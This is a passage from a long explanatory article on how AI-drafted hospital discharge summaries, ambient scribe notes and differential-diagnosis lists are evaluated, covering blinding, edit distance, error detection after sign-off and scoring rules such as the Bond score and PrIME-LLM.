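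Without the source record, a reviewer can notice contradictions, gaps in the story and differences between the two versions, but will usually miss a plausible fabrication or an omission that both texts share. Mehri and colleagues report that their reviewers found no fabricated content, but this is weak evidence that there was none.

They reply that family doctors also read summaries without seeing the full hospital record. That supports asking readers without the record whether a summary is clear and useful, but not relying on them to judge whether it is correct, because a family doctor who cannot check a dose against the record may act on a wrong one.

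#### One-line emergency summaries

A study of very short summaries illustrates how giving reviewers only part of the record can also favor the model. Emergency physicians often open their notes with a sentence that combines the patient's background with the reason for the visit. For Mrs. Doyle, it might be "67-year-old woman with high blood pressure, three weeks after a knee replacement, with two days of breathlessness and chest pain."

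Golchini and colleagues had GPT-4o write such sentences for 99 emergency visits at UCSF by patients who had stayed in the hospital before. The model received the reason for the new visit, chose from up to seven notes from the previous stay, and used three physician-written examples as a guide. Twenty-one emergency physicians then compared the generated sentences with the originals, with one reviewer per visit.

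On a 5-point scale, the generated sentences scored higher than the physicians' for accuracy (4.18 vs. 3.40), completeness (3.69 vs. 3.25) and clinical usefulness (3.88 vs. 3.21). The preferences were less decisive, as reviewers chose the generated sentence 50 times and the physician's 38 times, with 11 ties. Excluding ties, the model won 57 percent of the comparisons (95 percent confidence interval, 46 to 67 percent), so reviewers may have no overall preference.

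The treating physicians wrote their sentences during live shifts, after seeing and questioning the patient. The model worked from the earlier notes, and reviewers checked both sentences against those notes, so anything a physician had learned at the bedside could look like an error. One reviewer preferred the generated sentence because the patient was "not actually on oxygen." The physician's sentence had apparently said the patient was. The physician may have been wrong, or the patient may have needed oxygen that day, and the reviewer could not tell which from notes on an earlier stay.

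To reduce this problem, Golchini and colleagues dropped 12 of 111 completed reviews because the physician's sentence described a different complaint from the one given to the model. They acknowledge that the remaining differences are "likely upper bounds" on the model's true advantage. Having only one reviewer per visit adds uncertainty, since some reviewers graded much more strictly than others and the researchers could not measure rater agreement.

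The reviewers' comments also suggest that the two kinds of sentence have different strengths. Reviewers often praised the generated sentences for matching the chart and getting dates right. They liked physicians' sentences that picked out the part of a patient's history relevant to the current complaint, such as an earlier drug-resistant infection in someone with abdominal pain. An average score cannot show whether a physician would do better by combining the two.

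In three of the nine test cases in the *JMIR AI* study, the doctor reported that even the full record lacked necessary information and that they had to consult the team that had treated the patient. Carenzo and colleagues explain that physicians rarely record when they have completed a task, so the model has to guess which actions still need follow-up. A reviewer with the same notes also has to guess which tasks are unfinished.

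### Style that reveals the author

Reviewers who aren't told who wrote a summary may still be able to tell from its style. In the San Francisco study, the physicians' narratives contained more abbreviations and more blanks where software had removed identifying details, and the researchers acknowledge that reviewers may have guessed which narratives physicians had written.

In the Groningen study, reviewers could often have told from length alone whether a physician had written a text. The generated texts ran from 68 to 176 words, while the physicians' texts ran from 40 to 966 and averaged 204, so any text longer than 176 words was by a physician. Each reviewer rated about 73 pairs, enough to notice the pattern. Mehri and colleagues mention an earlier study by their group in which clinicians correctly identified most generated summaries but trusted both kinds about equally. This is somewhat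 reassuring, but clinicians who report equal trust may still grade a text differently when they recognize its source.

In the emergency study, Golchini and colleagues tried to make the generated and physician-written summaries more alike in style. GPT-4o used standard abbreviations inconsistently in early tests, so they added a guide to medical abbreviations to the prompt, partly because the inconsistency could have revealed which summaries GPT-4o had written.

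Knowing who wrote a summary could bias ratings in either direction. A reviewer who distrusts the technology may look harder for mistakes, while one who hopes to be spared paperwork may be lenient. *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports* (Velásquez-Villegas, Alonso Solís and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of 120 reports from a Spanish hospital, each labeled by source. Primary care physicians still gave the generated versions a higher average score (8.14 out of 10, compared with 7.30), so a label doesn't always put the model at a disadvantage. But without a blinded group for comparison, nobody can tell how much the labels affected the scores. The researchers say that labeling gave reviewers a known reference point, although they concede that they could have hidden the labels.

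Allergies were an exception to the average result. The physicians' reports scored 2.69 out of 3 and the generated ones 2.46, because the generated ones tended to use stock phrases that did not make clear whether anyone had checked for allergies. A mistake about a drug allergy can kill, so this difference may matter more than the model's largest gain, which was in family history.

Researchers can test whether style affects the ratings by asking reviewers to score each text and then guess who wrote it. If the model's texts score equally well whether or not reviewers guess correctly, recognition probably has little influence on the ratings.

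### Short stays

Most of the evidence comes from short hospital stays. The San Francisco team chose stays of three to six days and excluded patients who had moved between specialties and stays with more than 31,000 tokens of notes (very roughly 23,000 words). In London, the median stay was three days, so half the patients stayed no longer than Mrs. Doyle.

A six-week hospital stay with two operations and a period in intensive care is harder to summarize. The record is longer, the plans change more often, and specialists may contradict one another. The next doctor also needs the summary more, because reading the original notes would take hours. The model might do worse on such a stay because there is more to miss, but so might the physician, especially one who took over the patient's care on the last day.

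The existing data cannot settle this. In the *JMIR AI* study, where stays averaged 15 days, Carenzo and colleagues found no significant relation between length of stay and the doctors' willingness to sign. But they had only 48 ratings, mostly from cases they had used to develop the prompt, so they could easily have missed a relation. In the emergency study, the generated sentences scored about equally well whether the notes were long or short, but the model never had more than seven notes to read.

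The San Francisco researchers say they chose short stays because the model available when they selected the cases could not read more text, and because reviewers would have had to read every note. Newer models have largely overcome the text limit, but a fair comparison for a six-week stay still requires someone to read six weeks of notes.

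## Drafts that clinicians edit and sign in daily practice

In the blinded comparisons, reviewers graded the model's unedited drafts. In a hospital, a clinician edits and signs the draft, and only the signed document reaches the next doctor. Editing can make up for a weak draft. In the San Francisco study, an editor who removed about 37 percent of the model's errors and added none would have brought the generated narratives level with the physicians'. Researchers use several measures to find out whether busy clinicians remove that many.

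| Measure | Definition | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Use rate | Share of drafts from which a clinician takes text for the final document | One copied sentence can count as use |
| Edit distance | Smallest number of changes that turns the draft into the signed text | Changes of style count as much as corrections |
| Time saved | Difference in writing time with and without drafts | Users' estimates can far exceed the logged time |
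| Errors remaining after sign-off | Fabrications, inaccuracies and omissions in the signed document | Someone has to check the source record to find them |
| Clinician burden | Survey scores for workload or exhaustion | Clinicians know whether they have the tool |
| Patient understanding | How well the patient's or family's account matches the record | It also depends on what staff tell them |

### Edit distance

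The usual form of edit distance, the Levenshtein distance, counts insertions, deletions and substitutions of words or characters. Dividing the count by the length of the draft allows a fair comparison between long and short texts. Here are two edits to Mrs. Doyle's summary, counted in words:

- "She should take ibuprofen with apixaban" becomes "She should not take ibuprofen with apixaban." The distance is 1, or 17 percent of the draft's six words.
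- "She received apixaban for a pulmonary embolism" becomes "Apixaban started for PE." The distance is 6, or 86 percent of the draft's seven words.

Edit distance is a fair measure of how much retyping a draft requires, but it can't show whether the retyping removed the errors. One edit could prevent a serious bleed, while another of similar size changes only the style. A distance of zero is also ambiguous, since the draft may have been right or the clinician may have signed it unread.

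### The editing study at NYU Langone

Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model*, measured both the editing of summaries and the result. They took 100 general medicine admissions of four to eight days, each with one hospital course summary written by a physician and another by a model inside the record software. Ten residents, who didn't know which summaries the model had written, had ten minutes to read a patient's record and three minutes to edit. They aimed to make the text complete, concise, cohesive and free of fabrications.

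The residents changed 31.5 percent of the generated text and 44.8 percent of the physicians' text. Their edits also changed the meaning of the generated text less (2.4 percent compared with 4.9 percent). Eight hospitalists, also blinded, then compared the edited versions on scales from −10 to 10. They rated the generated versions 3.0 points better for completeness and 1.0 point worse for fabrications, with no clear difference in concision or cohesion.

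The overall scores did not clearly differ either, but as with the Groningen totals, a strength can offset a weakness. Here, completeness can offset fabrications, and a family doctor might not accept one in exchange for the other. The fabrications are also more worrying than their small average suggests, because they remained after a resident had tried to remove them. Less editing may therefore mean that the drafts were better, that the residents missed more of their problems, or both.

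*Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries* (Subramanian and Rosner, 2025) points out that the residents did not know the patients and had only ten minutes with each record, which may have kept them from noticing subtle errors. A treating physician would more easily spot an event that never happened. But familiarity could also make omissions harder to notice, because a physician who remembers a nodule may not realize that the draft leaves it out.

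### Stanford's MedAgentBrief pilot

The physicians in a pilot at Stanford were editing summaries of their own patients. Eleven senior hospitalists on one unit received drafts for ten weeks from August 2025. This was the pilot behind the error rates of 25, 20 and 2 percent that epocrates reported. The tool, MedAgentBrief, worked as follows, according to the team's conference abstract, *MedAgentBrief*, and TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*:

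1. At midnight, the software collected all the signed physician notes from the stay.
2. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a first draft from the admission history, the physical examination and the latest note.
3. The model revised the draft with the other notes in chronological order, cross-checked it and added citations.
4. The final version had a one-line description of the patient, a summary of each medical problem and a narrative of the stay.
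5. The physician received it by secure email with a feedback form and decided whether to use it.

The tool wrote 1,274 daily drafts for 384 discharges, and physicians used an edited draft in 219 of the discharge summaries (57 percent). They returned feedback on 100 drafts and judged that 88 could not have caused harm even if left unedited. They judged that eleven could have caused mild harm, though this was unlikely for nine. They thought the remaining draft was likely to cause moderate harm, but two investigators who reviewed it found no risk.

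#### Errors that physicians do not see

These harm ratings mostly describe drafts that physicians had chosen to use. Of the 100 drafts with feedback, 88 went into a final summary. Physicians rated 40 percent of the drafts they used but only 7 percent of the 165 they didn't. If they set aside the worst drafts, the rate of potential harm across all drafts was higher than 12 percent.

The ratings also leave out any error the physician overlooked. Suppose Mrs. Doyle's physician has forgotten the nodule and the draft omits it. The physician will report no omission and no potential for harm, and will sign a summary that could delay a cancer diagnosis. TechTarget quotes the researchers' argument that the omissions "were identifiable during physician review," but any omission that physicians reported must have been identifiable. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence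 chart review*, about a summarizing tool in a multi-hospital system, warns that missing information is harder to detect than fabrications.

The San Francisco reviewers, who had all the notes and were assigned to find errors, counted 1.75 omissions per generated narrative. The Stanford physicians reported omissions in only a quarter of the drafts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a newer model, probably did omit less, but some of the difference may be because the Stanford physicians were not searching as hard.

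#### Time and burnout

Seven of the physicians had earlier time records for comparison. During the pilot, the median time per summary fell by at most 2.9 minutes for five of them, while the other two spent up to 1.5 minutes more. TechTarget reports 2.9 minutes as the average saving, but the team's abstract gives it as the largest. Even so, more than 65 percent of the physicians thought the tool saved them time, and nearly a third put the saving at over 15 minutes per summary. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries* gives the usual writing time as 15 to 30 minutes, so a saving that large would be most or all of the job in many cases.

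The mean score for work exhaustion fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4. The researchers conclude that the main benefit is reduced mental effort rather than time saved. Their workload questionnaire offers little support for this. Its average score fell only from 57.5 to 52.3, which could easily be chance, and three of the ten respondents reported a higher mental load. With so few respondents and no comparison group, the fall in exhaustion could also reflect an easier season on the unit or the pleasure of trying something new.

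### Copied text in a Dutch hospital

The rate at which clinicians use drafts depends on what counts as use. Nadalini, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *Phase 1 Implementation of LLM-generated Discharge Summaries showing high Adoption*, followed 21 residents and four physician assistants who generated 379 drafts over nine weeks. The users copied text from the draft in 58.5 percent of admissions, but the researchers could trace generated text in only 29.1 percent of the final letters, so "high adoption" fits the first figure better than the second. Users may have deleted the pasted text or rewritten it so thoroughly that it was no longer recognizable.

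After the pilot, 91.3 percent of the users who answered wanted to keep using the tool, and 86.9 percent said it had reduced their documentation time. Stanford's experience is a good reason not to treat these reports of saved time as a measurement. Nadalini and colleagues acknowledge that documentation time remains difficult to measure accurately and that later evaluations will need to measure it.

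### Editing a draft compared with writing from scratch

Estimates of the time saved vary widely across controlled experiments. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a pilot trial at Kyoto University Hospital in 2025, randomly assigned 21 eye-department physicians to edit drafts or to write documents themselves from templates. Seventeen finished, each working through six simulated patient records. Editing a discharge summary took 59 seconds less than writing one, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 151 seconds less to 32 seconds more. Referral letters took longer with a draft.

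*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, a South Korean study, found a far larger time saving. With drafts, physicians needed only 43 percent of the time they took to write notes themselves (95 percent confidence interval 39 to 47). But the six physicians wrote their own notes first and edited the drafts after an hour's break. The 300 notes of each kind came from only 50 cases, so each physician had apparently already read about every patient before editing the drafts. That familiarity could account for a good part of the saving.

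The Korean study also shows that editing doesn't always improve a draft. According to the urgent care journal JUCM, reviewers gave the edited notes 4.23 out of 5 for completeness, compared with 4.34 for the unedited drafts and 4.03 for the notes physicians wrote alone. The physicians presumably cut some details that the reviewers wanted.

### A randomized trial in a pediatric emergency department

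The most direct evidence on which errors survive editing comes from a trial posted on the preprint server medRxiv in October 2026. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the researchers randomly assigned 153 children leaving a pediatric emergency department to two groups. Clinicians assembled the discharge documents from standard templates in one group and started from drafts by an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) running on the hospital's own computers in the other. The analysis covers 117 children, 59 in the template group and 58 in the draft group.

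Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts. By edit rate alone, this looks like careful review, but the results differed sharply by type of error:

| Error in the draft | Found | Corrected before signing | Left in the signed document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition that the record did not support | 22 | 18 (82%) | 4 |
| Wrong expansion of an abbreviation | 22 | 6 (27%) | 16 |

The difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance, even with only 22 errors of each type. If the errors are independent, the 95 percent confidence intervals are 60 to 95 percent for the additions and 11 to 50 percent for the abbreviations. The uncertainty is greater if the model repeatedly misread the same few abbreviations or if a few clinicians missed most of these errors.

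A clinician who has just examined the child may well wonder where a fabricated addition came from. A wrongly expanded abbreviation, such as multiple sclerosis for mitral stenosis, replaces one diagnosis with another, so a physician who expects a diagnosis there may not notice the error. This explanation is plausible, but the counts alone don't establish it.

None of the 117 final records for physicians had a discrepancy that the reviewers considered seriously consequential. This is reassuring about common dangers but not rare ones, because only 58 of those records came from the draft group, and the true rate in that group could still be as high as about 6 percent. A minor error can also matter later, because once a clinician signs a document with a wrong expansion, the mistake becomes part of the source record, and anyone who checks the next summary against that record will find support for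 it.

The trial's main outcome was how well the family's understanding at follow-up matched the record. The drafts made no detectable difference (−0.01 between groups, 95 percent confidence interval −0.12 to 0.10). If the score runs from 0 to 1, as these numbers suggest, the trial rules out a gain of more than about 10 percentage points but not a smaller one. The analysis also leaves out 36 of the 153 children, and families who could not be reached may have understood less than the others.

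A trial of this kind is still needed for longer hospital stays. *The Accuracy and Efficacy of Large Language Model Written Hospital Course Summaries* is a registered study with a randomized phase and a planned enrollment of about 786 patients. It is designed to evaluate the safety of generated hospital course summaries before and after residents edit them.

### Notes drafted from recorded consultations

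An ambient scribe is software that records a conversation between clinician and patient and drafts a note from it. The clinician was present for the whole recording and usually edits the note soon afterward, so the draft should be easier to check than a summary of many people's notes. Scribes also have the best evidence from randomized trials.

In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to one of two AI scribes, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to their usual way of working. Over two months, physicians with a scribe used it in only about three out of ten visits. Writing time per note fell by 9.5 percent with Nabla relative to the control group (95 percent confidence interval 1.8 to 17.2). With DAX, the difference was 1.7 percent and could easily be due to chance.

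UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that Nabla users' time per note fell from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds. Physicians in the control group, who had no scribe, also got 18 seconds faster, so the estimated saving from Nabla is about 23 seconds rather than 41. That estimate is an average over all notes, including the many that Nabla users wrote without it. If those notes took as long as before, the saving at a visit with the scribe was closer to 80 seconds.

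*Effects of an ambient AI scribe used to document patient encounters* (2026), a September study at several hospitals, compared clinicians before and after they got a scribe and concluded that the scribe reduces the burden of documentation. Hospital evidence is welcome because most scribe studies cover outpatient visits, but a before-and-after design would also have attributed the control group's 18 seconds to the scribe.

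Other studies mostly find modest savings too:

- At UW Health in Wisconsin, researchers gave 66 clinicians a scribe in three waves and chose each clinician's wave at random, so that those still waiting served as a comparison (UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* describes the design). Documentation time fell by 0.36 hours, or about 22 minutes, a day without a loss of note quality, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*.
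- Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* describes a comparison of more than 1,800 scribe users with 6,770 colleagues at the same institutions. Users spent 13.4 fewer minutes in the record software for every eight hours of scheduled patient time, by the figures in *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*.
- For *Ambient scribe in general practice*, observers timed family doctors at work. Documentation took 42.7 seconds less per consultation, but the consultation as a whole was no shorter. The notes became longer, with more signs and plans but fewer symptoms.

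There is less evidence on accuracy. Physicians in the Lukac trial reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally," with average ratings of 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla on a five-point scale. Omissions and wrong pronouns were the most common, and there was one mild safety event. These are again errors that physicians noticed, and the figures don't measure how many remained in the signed notes.

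Work exhaustion fell by 0.32 points with DAX and 0.23 with Nabla relative to the control group, on the same 0-to-4 scale the Stanford pilot used. The confidence interval for Nabla just includes zero. The pilot's fall of 0.55 points was about twice as large, as one might expect from a study without a control group. Even the randomized result may partly reflect enthusiasm, since the physicians had volunteered and knew whether they had a scribe.

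### Monitoring when feedback falls

A pilot lasts a few weeks and involves volunteers who expect to fill in forms. Afterward, the hospital has to find errors among thousands of documents, and the clinicians who produce them have stopped giving feedback. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel saw this happen at a university hospital in Brussels, as they report in *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records*. They used the open-weight model Qwen3-235B to build an assistant into the hospital's record software that answers questions about patients, summarizes records and drafts notes.

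In a one-month pilot, 28 physicians rated 47 of the assistant's 815 replies (5.8 percent). The hospital then opened the assistant to all staff. Over about five months in 2025, 1,028 people had 14,910 conversations with it and left 190 ratings, covering less than 1 percent of its replies. Griot and colleagues suggest that clinicians rarely rated replies because they were short of time, the software did not require ratings, and a reply that was just good enough did not seem worth the extra clicks.

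The few ratings were not a reliable sample either. During the pilot, none of the 73 conversations that began with a request to draft part of a note received feedback. One physician gave a reply a thumbs-up but commented that it had misreported an eye operation. A hospital that tracked only the share of positive ratings would have counted that reply as a success.

Griot and colleagues recommend randomly sampling conversations and automatically detecting unsafe replies. For discharge summaries, a useful sample would include drafts that clinicians rejected or signed unchanged, because voluntary feedback is likely to miss both. For each patient, the hospital would have to keep the unedited draft, the signed document and the source record as it stood when the model wrote the draft. Yesil proposes software that compares the draft with the signed document. This would identify the passages that clinicians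 kept, but reviewers would need the source record to find errors in them.

A modest sample can reveal a common problem. If 2 percent of signed summaries contain a serious error, a random sample of 150 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. But detecting a rise from 2 to 3 percent would take thousands of summaries, more than most hospitals could have clinicians check.

Automated graders could cover more documents. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* proposes its jury of models for continuous monitoring, although someone must first choose the key facts for each patient. Clinicians would also have to check a random sample of the documents that the grader passed, because checking only flagged documents would reveal its false alarms but not the errors it missed.

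An error rate for one version of the software may not hold for the next. The Brussels hospital tests each new model on medical exam questions and its own standard tasks, then has a group of physicians try it in real work before releasing it to everyone. Exam questions are a poor test of whether a model drops follow-up plans or misreads abbreviations, so a hospital that relies on signed drafts would also need to repeat its audit of signed documents after each update.

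## Scoring a list of possible diagnoses

Reviewers can't check a differential diagnosis against the source record, as they can a discharge summary, because the record doesn't yet contain the answer when a physician draws up the list. Researchers therefore use cases in which the diagnosis was later established, give the model only the information from before then, and check whether its list includes that diagnosis.

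Brodeur and colleagues trace this method to *Reasoning foundations of medical diagnosis* (Ledley and Lusted, *Science*, 1959), which called for testing medical computer systems on difficult cases. The test cases usually come from the clinicopathological conferences (CPCs) of Massachusetts General Hospital, which the physician Richard Cabot introduced in 1923, according to *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025). At a conference, an expert hears a patient's history and preliminary test results, then argues for a differential and a final diagnosis. *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023) explains that the published cases are puzzles that end with a diagnosis confirmed by pathology.

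Software did fairly well on such cases before language models. *Evaluation of medical decision support systems (DDX generators) using real medical cases* tested a program called Isabel on 50 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Isabel included the correct diagnosis in 68 percent of them, compared with 28 percent for two of the study's authors. But Isabel can list up to 100 conditions, which makes it much more likely to include the right one.

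### Top-k accuracy and the Bond score

Top-k accuracy takes account of length by looking only at the start of the list:

top-k accuracy = cases with the correct diagnosis among the first k / all cases

Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which the first diagnosis listed is correct, and top-10 accuracy is the share in which any of the first ten is correct. For both, someone has to decide whether a diagnosis worded differently from the reference answer is correct. In *ChatGPT-Generated Differential Diagnosis Lists for Complex Case–Derived Clinical Vignettes*, two physicians accepted a diagnosis if it was close enough to lead to prompt and appropriate treatment.

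The Bond score gives partial credit instead. It depends on the best suggestion anywhere on the list:

- 5: the exact diagnosis
- 4: something very close
- 3: something closely related that might have helped
- 2: something related that probably would not have helped
- 0: nothing close

Mrs. Doyle turned out to have a pulmonary embolism. Suppose three models produced these lists before her CT scan:

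- List A: pulmonary embolism, pneumonia, heart attack, heart failure.
- List B: pneumonia, deep vein thrombosis (a clot in a leg vein), heart attack.
- List C: pneumonia, heart attack, heart failure, pleurisy, broken rib, muscle strain, gallstones, panic attack, pulmonary embolism, shingles, lung cancer, aortic dissection (a tear in the body's main artery).

The last two columns compare each list with her physician's list, which had the same four conditions as list A. Precision is the share of a list's conditions that the physician also named, and recall is the share of the physician's conditions that the list includes. *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* (2026) scores models this way on 302 CPC cases.

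| List | Top-1 | Top-5 | Top-10 | Bond score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 | 4/4 | 4/4 |
| B | No | No | No | 3 | 2/3 | 2/4 |
| C | No | No | Yes | 5 | 4/12 | 4/4 |

List C gets the same Bond score as list A, although it puts the correct diagnosis ninth, after a panic attack. List B's score depends on the grader. A leg clot is a different diagnosis from the correct one, but the same drug treats both, so another grader could defend a 4 instead of a 3. Many studies count only scores of 4 and 5 as successes, so in those studies the grader's choice would decide whether list B passes.

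Some researchers penalize padding directly. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) counts only a list's best N suggestions, where N is the number of conditions on the reference list. It then subtracts a point for every suggestion beyond 10 or 2N, whichever is larger. For Mrs. Doyle, N is 4 and the limit is 10, so list C would earn four points and lose two. A model could still pad its list to 10 suggestions without losing points.

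*H-DDx* (2025) gives partial credit for near misses, which it identifies by how close two diagnoses are in ICD-10, the international classification of diseases. This removes some of the graders' discretion, but the classification doesn't always reflect what helps a patient. ICD-10 puts leg clots, lung clots and heart attacks in three separate blocks of its chapter on circulatory disease, so by that measure a leg clot is no closer to Mrs. Doyle's diagnosis than a heart attack is.

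### Three scores for the same CPC answers

Brodeur and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1-preview 143 CPC cases published between 2021 and September 2024. The paper reports the results under three rules:

| What counts as success | Share of cases | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis in first place | 52% | 44 to 61 |
| Correct diagnosis anywhere on the list | 78.3% | 70.7 to 84.8 |
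| Correct, very close or potentially helpful diagnosis on the list | 97.9% | 94.0 to 99.6 |

In about 38 cases, the correct diagnosis was on the list but not first. In another 28, the list had only something close or potentially helpful. The model therefore solves half of these cases or nearly all of them, depending on which answers count as correct.

The choice of scoring rule makes a larger difference than a new generation of models did. On 70 of the cases, o1-preview gave an exact or very close diagnosis in 88.6 percent, compared with 72.9 percent for GPT-4, a gap of 16 points. Scores under the strictest and most lenient rules differ by 46 points. The 88.6 percent is not directly comparable with the 78.3 percent, because it comes from a fourth rule, a Bond score of at least 4, and a different set of cases.

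A list of diagnoses can get a perfect Bond score of 5 even if the correct one isn't ranked first. For a patient infected with *Erysipelothrix*, a bacterium that people usually catch from animals, o1-preview ranked anthrax as the most likely diagnosis, tularemia second and the correct infection third, and got a 5. GPT-4 listed other bacterial skin infections and got a 3. The o1-preview list was better, but a physician who acted on its first suggestion would have started by investigating anthrax.

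On 101 of the cases, o1-preview also had higher top-1 and top-10 accuracy than a group of physicians. CPC cases are a demanding test of medical knowledge, but an editor has already picked out the relevant facts, and many of the diseases are rare. The emergency department experiment is therefore a better guide to ordinary hospital work.

### Seventy-six emergency patients

Brodeur and colleagues used the records of 76 randomly selected patients admitted from the emergency department at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Two attending physicians in internal medicine and two models, o1 and GPT-4o, each listed up to five possible diagnoses at three points in each patient's care: triage by a nurse, evaluation by the emergency physician, and admission to a ward or intensive care. At each point, the physicians and models worked from the text recorded so far.

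Two other attending physicians read each patient's whole record, including later visits, to settle the final diagnosis, and then scored the lists. A Bond score of 4 or 5 counted as a success.

| Point in care | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's evaluation | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead was largest at triage, when the least information was available. At admission, it got only two more patients right than Physician 1 (62 compared with 60).

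#### How well the blinding worked

Physicians and models format their lists differently, so the researchers used software to extract the diagnoses, spell out abbreviations and present everything as a plain ranked list. An emergency physician compared 100 of these lists with the originals and found one change in meaning, which the researchers corrected.

The graders also guessed who had written each list. One answered "can't tell" for 83.6 percent of the lists and guessed correctly for 15.2 percent. The other answered "can't tell" for 94.4 percent and guessed correctly for 3.1 percent. Brodeur and colleagues call the blinding successful, and for most lists it was. But if these percentages are shares of all the lists, the first grader guessed on only 16.4 percent and was right more than nine times out of ten. A grader who recognizes a list may still score it fairly, but the model led Physician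 1 at triage by nine patients, so bias in even a few scores could matter.

Disagreement between the graders is a larger concern. They initially gave the same Bond score to only 54 percent of the lists (kappa 0.51) and settled the rest by discussion. Initial agreement in the CPC experiment was 84 percent. Real patients often have several problems at once, which probably makes it harder to judge how close a suggestion is to the final diagnosis.

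#### What 76 patients can show

With 76 patients, the 95 percent confidence interval for the model's 67.1 percent at triage runs from about 56 to 77 percent. If we treat the lists as separate samples, the interval for its 12-point lead over Physician 1 runs from about −4 to 27 points. That interval is too wide, because the lists cover the same patients. The researchers accounted for this and found significant differences at triage and at the emergency physician's evaluation, but not at admission.

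The comparison also included only two physicians, a limit that studying more patients would not fix. At admission, their scores differed by 9 points, more than three times the model's lead over the better one. Both were internists rather than emergency physicians, and neither could see or question the patient. The result is good evidence that o1 could match or beat two capable physicians at diagnosing from text, but weak evidence about how it compares with physicians in general.

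The text also contained other clinicians' opinions. According to the preprint by Brodeur and colleagues, the triage data included a presumptive diagnosis, and the later notes included the treating physicians' reasoning and plans. Some of the model's successes may therefore come from recognizing a good suggestion in the notes. The comparison is still fair because the physicians read the same notes, but the 81.6 percent doesn't measure how often the model would find the diagnosis without those opinions.

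The Public's Radio describes a patient in the study who had a pulmonary embolism and got worse after first improving. The medical team suspected that the medication wasn't working, but the model's output gave the likely cause as the patient's history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart, and this was correct. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told the station that the model would probably have done worse with the records of someone who had spent a month in the hospital.

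### PrIME-LLM

Two weeks before the *Science* paper appeared, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), from another Boston hospital group, published *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, which seems to reach the opposite conclusion. They tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, and concluded that models are good at final diagnoses but poor at differentials, and that nobody should rely on them for patients without supervision.

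The 29 cases were vignettes from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each vignette gives the patient's history, examination and test results in stages, with select-all-that-apply questions about the differential, the tests to order, the final diagnosis and the treatment. The researchers entered the questions as they appear in the manual, kept the earlier conversation in the model's context and ran every vignette three times. They turned off web search and left optional reasoning settings off, so some models could not work through a problem at length before answering.

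A medical student compared each response with the manual's answer key. A response got full credit only if it included every correct option and no incorrect one. By this standard, every model failed more than 80 percent of the differential questions and fewer than 40 percent of the final-diagnosis questions, according to HealthDay (2026).

#### What an 80 percent failure rate means

Mass General Brigham's announcement, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, described this result as a failure to produce "an appropriate differential diagnosis" more than 80 percent of the time. That overstates the failure, because a model can judge most of the options correctly and still fail the question. If a question has ten options and a model judges each one correctly 85 percent of the time, independently of the others, it will get all ten right only about 20 percent of the time (0.85¹⁰) and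 fail the other 80 percent. A model has fewer chances to err on a question about the final diagnosis, because usually only one answer fits.

The study's main score confirms that the models did much better than the failure rate suggests. PrIME-LLM plots a model's accuracy in five areas on a five-sided chart and divides the area of the resulting shape by the area for a perfect model. If a₁ to a₅ are the accuracies in order around the chart, the score is:

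PrIME-LLM = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) / 5

A model with an accuracy of 0.2 on differentials and perfect accuracy everywhere else would score 0.68. Grok 4 scored 0.78, which requires an accuracy of at least 0.45 on differentials even if everything else was perfect. The accuracy used to calculate the score must therefore include partial credit. In the researchers' statistical model, accuracy on differential questions was only 8 points lower than on questions about tests, and about 21 points lower than on final diagnoses. Differentials were still the models' weakest area, but by a much smaller margin than the two failure rates imply.

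Rao and colleagues say their score separates models better than plain accuracy because it ranged from 0.64 to 0.78, while accuracy ranged from 0.81 to 0.90. Most of the extra spread comes from multiplying accuracies together. A model with an accuracy of 0.80 in all five areas scores 0.64, and one with 0.88 scores 0.77. The two measures rank the models almost identically (rank correlation 0.98). The score also depends on how the areas are arranged on the chart. A model with two accuracies of 0.5 and three of 1 scores 0.65 if the weak areas are next to each other and 0.60 if they aren't.

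In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis* (2026), family doctor Susana Manso García praises the study's design and the number of models it included. But she notes that using students as graders introduces some subjectivity, and that few others have validated the new score. Each response had only one grader, so the study doesn't measure how often a second grader would have disagreed.

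### Why the two papers disagree

| | Brodeur and colleagues, emergency patients | Rao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | Records of 76 real patients | 29 published teaching vignettes |
| Success | Up to five diagnoses, one exact or very close | Every correct option and no incorrect one |
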